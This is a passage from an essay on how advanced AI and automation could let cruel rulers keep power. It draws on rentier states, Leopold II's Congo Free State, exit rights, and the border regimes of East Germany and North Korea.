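*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Its first reason is that governments control people partly by threatening them, and an AI agent has no fear, so "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all. Its second is that the regime would have growing numbers of redundant and angry citizens. The first point is serious, and a dictator would be unwise to hand his army to a system he doesn't understand. But his enemies can't bribe or frighten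 a machine that has no greed or fear, and if he loses control of it, his subjects have no particular reason to expect it to treat them better. The second point is weaker. Redundant citizens have brought down governments when soldiers refused to fire on them, and automated forces would remove the obstacle of that refusal.

Caplan's mechanism also weakens. A regime has to expose its future leaders to the outside world only if it needs their help to keep up with its rivals. AI systems could study foreign science in their place, and a ruler who doesn't die doesn't need a successor.

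### Oil states as a preview

The nearest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which get more of their revenue from oil or other resources than from taxing their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) uses them as its model for what AI could do to government. These states become less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a state that doesn't need people for its core functions might become even less responsive. Citizens would also find it harder to hold the state to account if AI systems replaced the officials they can now question, because the systems' decisions may be too complex for them to review.

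*Resolving the automation paradox* notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labour shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom, with Norway as the counterexample. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang had ruled undemocratically for about fifteen years when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. Average income rose to among the highest in Africa, but much of the population stayed poor, and Obiang went on to rule for more than four decades in all. It's unclear how much of this pattern oil causes. In a 2011 paper, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian.

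The Gulf monarchies complicate the comparison in another way. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, get public jobs and generous services. So economic usefulness can't fully explain how rulers treat people. Perhaps these rulers value their citizens' loyalty, or feel bound to them by kinship and custom. The second possibility is reassuring about ordinary autocrats, who may go on treating people decently out of habit or affection when they no longer have to, but not about sadists.

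Oil also never fully removed rulers' need for workers and soldiers. In 1978 strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's revenue, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would have had neither problem, so AI could probably make a ruler less dependent on his subjects than oil has.

### Whether cruel domains fall behind

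An optimist could accept all of this and reply that cruel domains will lose ground to kinder ones and eventually disappear, because cruelty is inefficient. Terror makes people hide bad news, drives away talent and wastes lives that could have been productive.

There is decent evidence that fanatical regimes fall behind their rivals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt at rapid industrialisation, and the Nazi nuclear programme, which failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". ISIS wasted resources defending an unimportant town because it was the prophesied site of the final battle. AI could make these handicaps worse if a regime insists on systems that repeat its doctrine while its rivals build systems designed to find the truth. But fanatical regimes have partly compensated by letting some specialists think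 freely and stealing technology from more open societies. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy.

A sadist may not have these handicaps. He can believe everything in the physics textbooks and leave his AI alone to do good science. His cruelty is then a form of consumption, like another ruler's palaces. Suppose a domain could grow by 4% a year, and spending 1% of its output on cruelty lowers this to 3.96%. After a century it would be only about 4% smaller than it could have been. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) gives some historical support for the idea that regimes can survive this. According to its abstract, only a small fraction of the brutality of the twentieth century's totalitarian governments was necessary to keep them in power. They mostly used it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with machines for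 servants would have less need to do this, so a regime that was brutal for practical reasons might become milder, but a sadist's wouldn't.

Competition between rulers could work against their subjects. Once subjects produce little, a ruler who spends less on feeding and educating them has more left for weapons and growth. Even a decent ruler who would willingly pay for their care then has a reason to cut it. The fanaticism essay also raises the possibility that a regime could profit greatly from driving digital minds in ways that cause them extreme suffering.

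Even a domain that falls behind need not collapse. If a domain starts with 5% of the world's resources and grows at 2% a year while everyone else grows at 4%, its share falls to about 0.75% after a century, but its resources grow about sevenfold. If it devotes a fixed fraction of those resources to cruelty, its spending on cruelty also grows about sevenfold.

The decline reduces the share of its resources that the rest of the world would have to commit to conquest. If invaders need ten times the defender's resources, that share falls from 53% at the start to about 7.5% a century later. If they need 200 times as much, even all of the rest of the world's resources wouldn't be enough at either date. Conquest would also still require someone who wants to carry it out.

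So falling behind is fatal under certain conditions. A rival may covet the territory, as Poland's neighbours did. The ruler may run out of money for the soldiers and officials who keep him in power. Or the leaders may mind being behind, as Gorbachev did when he loosened the Soviet system to make the country more productive. None of these conditions held in North Korea in the 1990s. Soviet aid had ended and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, but the government kept feeding the army, China preferred the regime to a collapse on its border, and the ruling family didn't attempt reforms like Gorbachev's. The fanaticism essay estimates that North Korea spends around 25% of its output on its military and nuclear programme.

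Advanced AI would weaken the second condition, since machines don't need salaries, though they do need chips and electricity. It might eventually weaken the others too. If useful technology has a limit, a backward domain that keeps learning or stealing will in time get close to it, and its rivals' lead in weapons will shrink.

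## The Congo Free State, a private domain among rival powers

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. It may be the closest historical parallel to the sadist's domain. He had the final say over a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium, although much stronger powers held colonies on its borders and had promised by treaty to look after the Congo's people. Leopold was not a sadist, as far as anyone knows, and he never visited the Congo, but his subjects suffered terribly for most of his rule.

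### How rivalry gave Leopold the Congo

From 1879 the explorer Henry Morton Stanley built a chain of trading posts along the lower Congo for Leopold, who ran the venture through the International Association of the Congo. The association had treaties with local chiefs, but at first no government recognised it as a state. Britain, France, Germany and Portugal all had interests in the river, and none of them wanted a rival to control it.

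On 26 February 1884 Britain signed a treaty with Portugal that backed the Portuguese claim to the mouth of the Congo. Swanepoel, in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo*, treats the treaty as the trigger for the diplomatic crisis that led to the Berlin Conference. Britain never ratified it, largely because the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, opposed it. On 23 April Leopold's Association promised France the first option on its territory if it ever had to sell. France could now let Leopold have the Congo in the hope that he would go bankrupt and have to sell, and France's rivals had a reason to keep him solvent.

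The United States recognised the Association that same month, Germany on 8 November, a week before the conference opened, and Britain on 16 December. Most of the other powers had recognised it in separate treaties by the time the conference closed on 26 February 1885. The conference itself never awarded Leopold the territory. Bismarck wanted to prevent a war over the Congo basin and keep it open to German trade, so ownership by the king of a small neutral country suited him. In April the Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to head the new state on the understanding that its union with Belgium would be "exclusively personal". Belgium therefore took no responsibility for the Congo, and its parliament had no say there.

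Leopold had presented himself since 1876 as a philanthropist who would open central Africa to science and trade and end the slave trade. The powers wrote similar aims into the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. They bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material well-being and to help suppress slavery. They also banned trade monopolies in the Congo basin, and import duties for at least twenty years. They assigned an international commission to supervise these principles, but only in areas where no power was sovereign, which excluded Leopold's state. They never set the commission up, so in practice Leopold was left to enforce the rules on his own state.

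### How the rubber system worked

The new state was short of money from the start. Roes (2010) writes in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* that the ban on import duties, which the powers relaxed in 1890, made this worse. Officials instead took food and ivory from the population and forced people to work as porters. So the ban, which was meant to protect foreign traders, probably increased the pressure on Leopold's subjects.

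In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared all "vacant" land, and everything that grew on it, to be state property. Vacant land meant almost any land people weren't farming, including most of the forests where wild rubber grew. The state let people stay on this land but banned them from selling what they gathered there to anyone but the state, and it required them to pay their taxes in labour. These measures turned much of the country into a plantation with a compulsory workforce, just as the new pneumatic tyre was driving up demand for rubber.

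Leopold leased large areas to private companies. The biggest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise, date from 1892, and he was a majority stakeholder in both. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how the concessions operated. One or two European agents ran each post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and set each man a quota of about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. Around Baringa, in Abir's territory, meeting the quota took about ten days out of every fourteen, and more as the vines ran out. The villages also had to feed the post. The agents' pay depended on how much rubber they sent back.

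Armed sentries enforced the quotas. They were usually recruited from other regions so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. A typical post had 25 to 80 sentries with modern rifles and another 65 to 100 in the villages with older guns. If a man missed his quota, they might whip him, kill him or hold his family hostage until he delivered. They also seized chiefs, and in July 1902 the villages around a single post had 44 chiefs in prison. Agents made escape harder by keeping censuses of the villagers and holding chiefs responsible for anyone who left.

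The sentries were backed by the Force Publique, Leopold's army of African soldiers under European officers. It recruited many of its soldiers from slaves it had supposedly liberated. On punitive expeditions, they burned villages and crops and killed the inhabitants. To stop soldiers wasting ammunition, officers demanded a human hand for every bullet used, and the soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them. A soldier who had missed, or had used the bullet to hunt, could make up the number by cutting a hand off a living person.

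Leopold's subjects resisted by fleeing, killing agents and cutting down rubber vines. One district commissioner, Jules Jacques, gave an order to warn villagers who had cut vines that if they did it again, "I will exterminate them to the last man". The army itself mutinied several times and took large areas out of the state's control. But the system turned the state's deficits into large surpluses by about 1900.

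The Congo Free State counts against the idea that a ruler who needs his subjects' labour will take care of them. Leopold depended heavily on rubber collectors, and there were no machines to replace them. But his agents earned more by getting rubber out quickly, whatever happened to the district afterwards. Plantations in Asia would soon end the boom in wild rubber, so the owners also had little reason to slow down. A ruler's dependence on workers protects them only if he expects to need them for a long time and can control the people who manage them for him.

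### One king, two governments

Leopold ruled the Congo by decree, but he was also king of Belgium, a fairly liberal country where he could act only through ministers who answered to parliament. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labour in 1889 and gave all adult men the vote in 1893, although wealthier and better-educated men could have more than one vote.

In *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory to explain why Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo differently. He argues that Leopold needed the support of many people in Belgium but only a few in the Congo. His *Leopold II and the selectorate* (2007) offers this as an alternative to a racial explanation.

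Comparing Leopold's rule in Belgium and the Congo holds the ruler constant, which is unusual, but the comparison has limits. Parliament made Belgium's reforms, and Leopold might have blocked some of them if he had been able to. Belgians and Congolese also differed in more than their political rights. Roes notes that the administration tolerated violence against Africans that nobody would have accepted in Europe, and justified it by the victims' supposed barbarity. But Mobutu Sese Seko, himself Congolese, also plundered the country between 1965 and 1997, so racism isn't necessary for this kind of rule.

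Events after Belgium took over don't settle which explanation is right. The Belgian parliament could now control the administration, but the Congolese had no vote. They were still forced to work, as expected under both explanations. The worst physical abuses gradually declined, however. According to Roes, forced cotton growing in the Belgian period was as coercive as rubber collection but lacked the same culture of violence. Some accountability to outsiders seems to have helped even people who had no vote.

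### How many people died

Nobody counted the population in 1885, so nobody knows how many people died under Leopold. The best-known figure, 10 million, appears in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), a widely read history by the journalist Adam Hochschild. Hochschild defends it in The American Conservative by citing a colonial commission and the historian Jan Vansina, who both thought that the population had fallen by half between 1880 and 1920. If about 10 million people were left in the 1920s, the population had been about 20 million and had fallen by about 10 million.

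The estimated population loss depends almost entirely on the starting population. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, puts the population in 1885 at between 10.5 and 15 million. If the population was about 10 million in the 1920s, the loss was between half a million and 5 million, or roughly 5% to 33%. Some older estimates use a starting population of 30 million and put the loss at more than 20 million. Critics of the high figures object that some are based on Stanley's fanciful calculations from what he saw on his travels.

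Even a reliable figure for the population decline wouldn't be a death toll for Leopold's regime. The forty years to 1920 include several years before he took power and twelve after he lost it. A population also shrinks when people leave or have fewer children, and birth rates did fall. Epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox killed great numbers of people.

Subtracting all the deaths from disease would be a mistake, however. Forced labour kept people from their fields and left them exhausted and malnourished, and the state's transport routes spread infection. Roes points out that some areas the major epidemics missed also lost much of their population. He draws a comparison with the Congo's more recent wars, in which the International Rescue Committee attributed only 0.4% of an estimated 5.4 million deaths directly to violence. He thinks that a firm total can't be established and that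 local studies would be more useful, but that the catastrophe was widespread and severe. That seems the safest position. We therefore can't learn much from the Congo about how harm grows with the size of a domain, because the harm itself is too uncertain.

### Effects a century later

The damage lasted much longer than the regime, at least in the rubber concessions. Lowes and Montero measured it by comparing people who live just inside the borders of two concessions, Abir and Anversoise, with people just outside, a method called regression discontinuity design. Officials drew these borders along river basins in 1892, when Europeans knew little about the interior, so which villages fell just inside was more or less arbitrary. If the two areas were similar beforehand and people just inside are worse off today, the concessions are a likely cause.

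The data come from household surveys in 2007 and 2014. Within 100 km of the borders, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of about 5. They were also about 26% less wealthy on an index of household possessions, and the share who could read was 15 percentage points lower. Children inside were shorter for their age. The estimates are not very precise. The standard error for schooling implies a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.6 fewer years.

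River basins might matter for some other reason, so the researchers ran the same test on the country's other major basins. The gaps at the concession borders were larger than at most of the others. Geography and rainfall also looked similar on both sides of the concession borders, as did precolonial societies, judging by the available evidence. People may have moved across the borders since, but only very selective migration could explain the whole gap.

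To find out why the effects lasted, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the former Anversoise concession. Respondents' home villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely than those outside to have elected chiefs, and their chiefs provided fewer services such as road maintenance. This fits the companies' practice of killing or replacing chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas. People with roots inside the concession were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another instead of on their chiefs.

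The study measures how much worse it was to live inside a concession than just outside it. People outside were still Leopold's subjects and often suffered too, so the total harm may have been larger than the study's estimate. The concessions lasted only fourteen years. If they could do this much damage to local government in that time, removing a cruel ruler may leave much of the harm in place.

### Eighteen years from exposure to annexation

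The first prominent public denunciation came in 1890, before the rubber system existed. George Washington Williams, an African-American historian who had travelled up the river, published an open letter accusing Leopold's state of fraud, slavery and cruelty. The letter caused a brief scandal. From the mid-1890s, missionaries reported killings and severed hands. In 1896 Leopold appointed a commission of missionaries to protect the local population, but gave it no real power. In 1897 an American magazine published the account of the English traveller Edward Glave, who had seen 21 human heads around an officer's flower bed.

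The more systematic evidence came from trade. Edmund Dene Morel worked for the Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo's cargo. In the late 1890s he noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but went back with mostly guns and ammunition, and very little to pay for those goods. He concluded that the workers were getting almost nothing. He began publishing his findings in 1900 and soon left the company to campaign full time.

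Merchants also complained, because Leopold's claim to the forests shut them out of a trade that the Berlin Act had promised to keep open. Roes describes their protests as the nucleus of the later humanitarian movement. This matters for the argument about rival powers because part of the pressure on Leopold came from people he had cheated, who wouldn't have had that grievance against a ruler who mistreated only his own subjects.

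In May 1903 the House of Commons called on the British government to act, and on 8 August the government asked the other signatories of the Berlin Act whether Leopold had broken it. It also sent its consul, Roger Casement, into the interior. He finished his report on 11 December, and Britain sent it to other capitals on 12 February 1904, in *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*. Casement had known the river in the 1880s, and at Lukolela, where he remembered about 5,000 people, he found fewer than 600. People there blamed sleeping sickness and hunger as well as the state's demands, so the dispute about causes dates from the earliest evidence.

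Morel founded the Congo Reform Association in 1904. The missionary Alice Seeley Harris photographed victims, including a father looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter, and campaigners showed the pictures at lantern lectures. The photographs were highly effective, but Roes observes that the focus on mutilation drew attention away from starvation and sexual violence, which affected more of the country.

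Leopold's government disputed much of Casement's report, and in 1904 he appointed his own commission of inquiry. Its three members heard hundreds of witnesses, many of them African, and their report of 30 October 1905 confirmed the main charges. The abuses then became a serious issue in Belgian politics. Leopold had limited forced labour to 40 hours a month in November 1903, but Brussels made it clear to officials that revenue should keep rising. Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908.

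Eighteen years passed between Williams's letter and the end of Leopold's rule. Britain sent Casement to investigate only after thirteen of those years, and Leopold kept control for almost five more after Casement's report. It isn't certain how much the campaign improved conditions in the Congo. Wild rubber was nearly exhausted in the upper Congo by 1905, and Abir and Anversoise gave up their operations in 1906. In some districts, according to Roes, exhausted vines, depopulation and desperate resistance had ended the rubber system before Belgium took over. International pressure contributed a great deal to the annexation, but some of the worst abuses might have declined without that pressure.

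### Why Leopold was easier to stop than a sadist

Leopold wanted revenue for himself and his imperial projects. Roes warns against explaining the violence by the king's character alone, since local officers, sentries and allied chiefs committed much of it for reasons of their own. The officer with the flower bed shows that cruel people can flourish under a ruler who merely doesn't care. But because Leopold mainly wanted what the Congo brought him, Belgium could offer him money to give it up, which a sadist would have had much less reason to accept. Belgium assumed about 110 million francs of the Congo's debts, promised 45.5 million for his unfinished building projects and granted him another 50 million, officially in gratitude for his sacrifices.

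Leopold also depended on outsiders. His rubber had to go through Antwerp, on ships whose clerks could read the cargo lists. In 1890 the Belgian parliament lent him 25 million francs in return for an option to annex the Congo ten years later, and it lent him more in 1895. He lived in Belgium, where newspapers could attack him. A controller with his own factories, power stations and AI would need little outside help, and might leave less evidence for outsiders to find.

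Belgium was also a successor the great powers could accept. France still had its claim to first refusal, and Britain would hardly have welcomed a larger French Congo. Annexation by Belgium, a small neutral state, removed Leopold without giving any great power an advantage. The twentieth domain may have no such successor, and then the fear of strengthening a rival would count against intervention.

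Other colonial powers were not always well placed to object either. France had introduced a similar system of concessions in its own part of the Congo, which shows that rivals may copy a profitable abuse instead of opposing it. Even Belgium's takeover only partly ended the abuses. Belgium phased out the labour tax between 1908 and 1910, but forced rubber collection continued past 1908 in areas such as the Kasai, and the colonial administration went on compelling people to work for decades.

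## Exit rights and closed borders

Some of Leopold's subjects escaped the rubber quotas by fleeing into the forest or across the river into French territory. They could do this without a rival power fighting for them or a ruler who valued their work, but they needed somewhere better to go, and France soon introduced a similar system on its side of the river.

A subject has *exit* if he can actually leave a domain and live somewhere else. A legal right to leave is much weaker, and most people already have one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes that right binding on the states that ratified it. North Korea ratified the covenant, but according to the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch, its authorities treat travelling abroad without documents as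 "treachery against the nation", which carries the death penalty.

Total bans on leaving are now rare. *No Way In or Out* (Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia 2024), a study for the research group Freedom House, counts at least 55 governments that restrict the movement of people they see as opponents. These governments revoke citizenship, refuse consular services, ban travel or control documents, and at least 38 of them control documents. A government doesn't need to stop everyone from leaving if it can stop the few people it doesn't want to lose.

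The legal right to leave also has a gap, because no state has a general duty to admit people who leave another. Refugee law forbids sending people back to persecution, but China, which has signed the refugee convention, returns North Koreans on the grounds that they are economic migrants.

### What the theories of exit assume

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing firm, organisation or state by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). He began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. Economists usually expect exit to discipline managers, since a firm that loses its customers has to improve or close, but here the state covered the lost revenue, and the customers who would have complained loudest had moved their goods to the roads. Rulers can also benefit when their critics leave. Hirschman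 noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and in February 2023 Nicaragua's government flew 222 political prisoners to the United States and stripped them of their citizenship.

Exit rescues the person who leaves. It may also push the ruler to treat everyone else better, but only if he minds losing people.

In Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), households choose among many towns with different taxes and services, and each moves to the town that suits it best. Towns that are too small try to attract residents. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have plenty of towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. These are tolerable simplifications for the suburbs of an American city, but they don't hold where a closed border stops people from moving or censorship keeps them from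 knowing what other places offer.

Robert Nozick gave exit a more ambitious role in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people disagree too much about the good life for one utopia to suit everybody, and proposed a framework of many communities, each with its own rules, which members are free to leave. A community could be very strict as long as nobody had to stay. In his thought experiment, anyone can imagine a new world and move there, so a community that offers a member less than he could get elsewhere will lose him. Nozick called a world that doesn't let people leave an "east-berlin". He recognised that a real framework would need some central authority to enforce the right to leave, and a world of twenty equal powers doesn't obviously have one.

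Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the state should leave cultural and religious groups alone, including some that treat their members badly, as long as members are free to leave. He had conceded in 1992 that this freedom is real only if a wider society is open to those who leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he adds that the right to exit depends on the group's character and the person's status within it.

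The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought the main problem with exit rights was some members' low status within the group. *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (Okin 2002) argues that girls in strongly patriarchal groups often get less schooling than boys, marry young, and stand to lose their children and livelihood if they leave. Many can't picture a life outside, or don't want to give up everyone they know just to be treated decently. The people who most need to leave are therefore often the least able to, and so they can't win better treatment by threatening to go. Men in the same group can often use that threat, though they need it less.

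North Korea is a partial exception. Of the 224 North Koreans who reached the South in 2025, 198 were women, according to The Korea Times' *224 N. Korean defectors enter S. Korea in 2025* (2026). King suggests in *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* that this is because men work in institutions that the state controls closely, while more women trade in the small market economy. Who gets out seems to depend more on gaps in surveillance than on need. But the inmates of the political prison camps, who most need to leave, have almost no way out, as Okin's argument would predict.

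### Five conditions

The theories take for granted several things that can each fail. A subject has exit only if:

1. he knows that life elsewhere is better;
2. the controller lets him go, or fails to stop him;
3. he has the means, such as money, health and a route;
4. another domain will admit him;
5. he leaves nobody behind whom the controller can punish.

Suppose each of the five conditions for leaving holds for 80% of subjects, independently of the others. All five then hold for 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of subjects, so about two-thirds can't leave, even though each condition alone would stop only 20%.

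The assumption that the conditions are independent matters a lot. If the same 20% of people fail every condition, the other 80% can leave, but if a different 20% fail each one, nobody can. In practice the failures probably cluster, because poor people tend to have less information and more dependants. Clustering raises the share who can get out, but the people left behind face every barrier. They are also hard to help, because removing one barrier leaves four others that still stop them from leaving.

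### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany removed the second condition almost overnight, while the others changed little. Its citizens could still watch West German television, and West Germany still treated those who arrived as its own citizens.

Around 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. That was about a seventh of the population. Departures peaked at around 330,000 in 1953, the year of a failed workers' uprising. The collection's *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)* also gives East German figures of 73,000 to 78,000 arrivals from the West in each year from 1954 to 1957, so the net loss was smaller than the total suggests.

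East Germany closed its border on 13 August 1961 and kept strengthening it. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* lists 8,507 people who escaped through the fortifications in the rest of 1961, 2,329 in 1965, 673 in 1975 and 160 in 1985. About 40,000 escaped this way from 1961 to 1988, and another 178,000 fled in other ways, for example through third countries. Chronik der Wende's *Flight from the Republic* puts everyone who fled between the building of the Wall and September 1989 at just under 95,000, so the two sources must define fleeing differently. Estimates of the dead also vary, from fewer than 200 at the Berlin Wall to around 1,100 at the inner-German border.

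About 383,000 people left with permission between 1961 and 1988, far more than got through the fortifications. In the early years most were of retirement age, so the government kept its workers and let go of people it would otherwise have had to support.

### North Korea since 2020

North Korea closed its border later and more completely. The table shows how many North Koreans arrived in South Korea each year, as counted by the South's Unification Ministry. The figures come from King, Daum's *Seoul opts to merge Hanawon resettlement centers* (2025) and The Straits Times' *‘Currently impossible’* (2026).

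| Year | Arrivals |
|---|---|
| 2009 (peak) | 2,914 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |
| 2025 | 224 |
| 2026 (first half) | 63 |

From 2020 to 2025, 1,015 North Koreans arrived in South Korea, fewer than in 2019 alone. In total, 34,538 have arrived since the late 1990s, equal to about 0.13% of North Korea's present population. The recent figures overstate how many people are now getting out of North Korea, because most of the latest arrivals left before the pandemic and spent years in China first.

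North Korea's government used the pandemic to seal the border with China, which had been the usual way out. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea sealing China border worsens crisis* (2024) compares satellite images of 321 kilometres of the border. Along that stretch, North Korea built almost 500 kilometres of new fence after 2019, mostly in a second layer, and raised the number of guard posts and other security facilities twentyfold, to 6,820. Guards had orders to shoot people who approached without permission, and those orders were still in force in September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026). Outside pressure on the regime had already made escape harder. After the United Nations tightened sanctions over nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, China imposed strict controls on its own side of the border.

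The other conditions have worsened too. Hwang Ji-sung, a people-smuggler who fled in 2009 and says he has helped about 3,000 others escape, told Park (2026, *Inside Hwang's network, moving defectors, cash across N. Korea's hardening border*) that the journey as far as Thailand used to cost about 4 million won and now costs about 15 million, or roughly $10,600. China used to send about half of the people it caught on to South Korea if Seoul asked, but Hwang says it stopped after defectors and human-rights groups criticised it publicly. In the North, security officers interrogate people they suspect of having relatives in the South. Some of those people are so frightened that they play along when a smuggler comes to fetch them, then report him.

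### Leaky borders and closed doors

Eritrea's border is much leakier. National service there can last indefinitely, and the government forbids most people of service age to leave. It has ordered guards to shoot and has fined the families of those who escaped. UN investigators in 2015 still cited estimates of about 5,000 departures a month, from a country of perhaps 5 million people. President Isaias Afwerki had been in power since independence in 1993, and the departures didn't bring him down. Emigrants send money home, and a ruler can keep some hold over them after they leave. Eritrea's government collects a 2% tax from many of them and, as Slipowitz and colleagues note, requires those who need consular services abroad to sign a "regret and repentance" form admitting that they left illegally or failed to complete their service.

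Jews trying to leave Nazi Germany in 1938 often couldn't find a country that would admit them. The German government wanted them to go and took most of what they owned when they did. In July, delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss where the refugees could live. Nearly all expressed sympathy and explained why their country couldn't take more. The Dominican Republic offered up to 100,000 places, but fewer than a thousand refugees settled there. By June 1939, about 309,000 Jews from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia had applied to enter the United States, which had roughly 27,000 places a year for them, so the queue was more than eleven years long. The German government banned Jewish emigration in October 1941 and murdered most of those who remained.

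More than half of Germany's Jews had left by then, so emigration saved many lives even though most countries admitted few refugees. But the period in which a murderous government lets its victims leave can be short, so a long wait for admission may be as deadly as a refusal.

The East Germans and North Koreans had a neighbouring state that regarded them as its own citizens, but the subjects of the twentieth domain may have no such neighbour. Other powers will also gain less from taking in workers once machines do most of the work, although they should be rich enough to support refugees easily if they want to.

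### Surveillance technology at the border

The physical barriers on the North Korean border are well documented, since anyone with satellite images can check them. The government has also installed cameras and strips of sand that preserve footprints. The evidence that artificial intelligence is used to police the border is weaker and mostly concerns China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says China has reportedly put up hundreds of facial-recognition cameras. Hwang told Park that facial recognition has made crossing much harder. He also said Chinese agents plant informers with tracking apps in groups of escapees. He supplied a photograph of a location tracker that he says the police hid inside a doll.

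UN investigators concluded in September 2025 that better surveillance technology had helped the North Korean government gain near-total control over its people, according to the BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*. The technology, the border fences and the orders to shoot all came in over roughly the same years, and nobody has separated the technology's effect from that of the other two. Some of the methods are very old. A Seoul rights group alleges that North Korean officials hold suspected defectors in a secret prison under their Beijing embassy before sending them home by force (Kim 2026, *North Korean embassy in China imprisoning suspected defectors*).

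None of these accounts describes a border where machines decide whom to stop or shoot. That is still a forecast, although the parts exist. Israel's fence around Gaza had cameras and guns that soldiers operated remotely. In October 2023 Hamas used drones to disable many of them and broke through, so such a border can fail badly against an armed organisation, but a family trying to slip out at night would have much less chance.

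### What a fully automated border would remove

Escapes have often depended on a guard. From the 1990s, North Koreans could bribe border soldiers to ignore crossings, and smugglers relied on this. Guards can also escape themselves, as the East German policeman Conrad Schumann did when he jumped over the barbed wire two days after the border closed. Others use their own judgement, as Harald Jäger did on the night of 9 November 1989. He was an officer at the Bornholmer Straße crossing in Berlin, and he opened the gate when he faced a growing crowd without clear orders. An automated gate would have stayed shut until somebody with authority opened it.

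Human guards also differ from one another. Suppose a smuggler can approach twenty guards, each with an independent 5% chance of taking a bribe. The chance that at least one would accept is 64%, the same figure as for a cruel ruler among twenty controllers, though the smuggler still has to find the right guard before another reports him. Twenty machines running the same software lack this variety, so if one lets nobody through, the others probably won't either. The uniformity could also help escapees, because someone who found a flaw in one machine could use it on the rest until the controller fixed it.

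Still, a ruler can greatly reduce corruption at the border without machines. A former trader told Human Rights Watch that North Korean soldiers were already turning down bribes in 2013 and 2014, after ideological training and a crackdown on corruption. Automation would mainly make such a border cheaper to run. The ruler would also not have to frighten the guards as well as everyone else, and machines would keep watch when people are tired or can't see.

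### Technology that helps people leave

Technology has also helped people escape. Hwang directs river crossings by phone, telling people which bend to wait at. The members of his network don't know one another, so one arrest can't expose them all. In 2015 his network brought out between 350 and 450 people, about 30% of that year's arrivals in the South. Smuggled USB drives with South Korean dramas have shown North Koreans how people live elsewhere. Gyuri Kang, who escaped by boat in 2023 with her mother and aunt, told a UN hearing that she found the dramas more credible than state propaganda. AI could also help by translating for escapees or planning their routes, but the ruler would have AI too, and would probably control the phones and the network they run on.

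The dramas seem to give a broadly accurate picture of life in the South. In a 2025 survey of about 2,500 North Koreans living there, which King summarises, 81.2% were satisfied with their lives, although they earned 23% less than people born in the South. Their main complaint was separation from their families. The survey covers only people who got out, so it doesn't measure how many others chose to stay for their families' sake.

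### When departures put pressure on a regime

In 1989, departures helped bring down the East German government. Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans crowded into West German embassies, and 343,854 people left in a single year. Hirschman (1993) found that private emigration and public protest worked together to bring down the regime, although his original theory suggested that so much exit would weaken protest by removing the discontented. The sight of so many people leaving drew others into the streets, including some who chanted that they were staying. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, builds a general theory of the revolution on this interaction.

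East Germany was an unusually favourable case. A richer state next door accepted everyone, an allied communist government let people leave through its territory, and the police and army mostly held their fire. The leaders also needed the people who were leaving, because many were doctors and skilled workers whom nobody could replace quickly. In Eritrea, where the government could spare many of its young people and make money from those who had left, mass emigration put far less pressure on the ruler.

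A controller whose machines do the work is more like the Eritrean government in this respect. If he is merely greedy, automation may make exit easier, because he no longer needs a captive workforce and may be glad to stop feeding his subjects. He might also release them in exchange for payment from them or from other governments. A fanatic may want to keep people he thinks deserve punishment, or may fear what they would tell the world. A sadist wants the domain so that he can hurt the people who would try to leave, so he would have every reason to put his best machines on the border. If his victims were digital minds running on his own computers, he wouldn't need a guarded border to hold them.

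## Digital minds held on a controller's own computers

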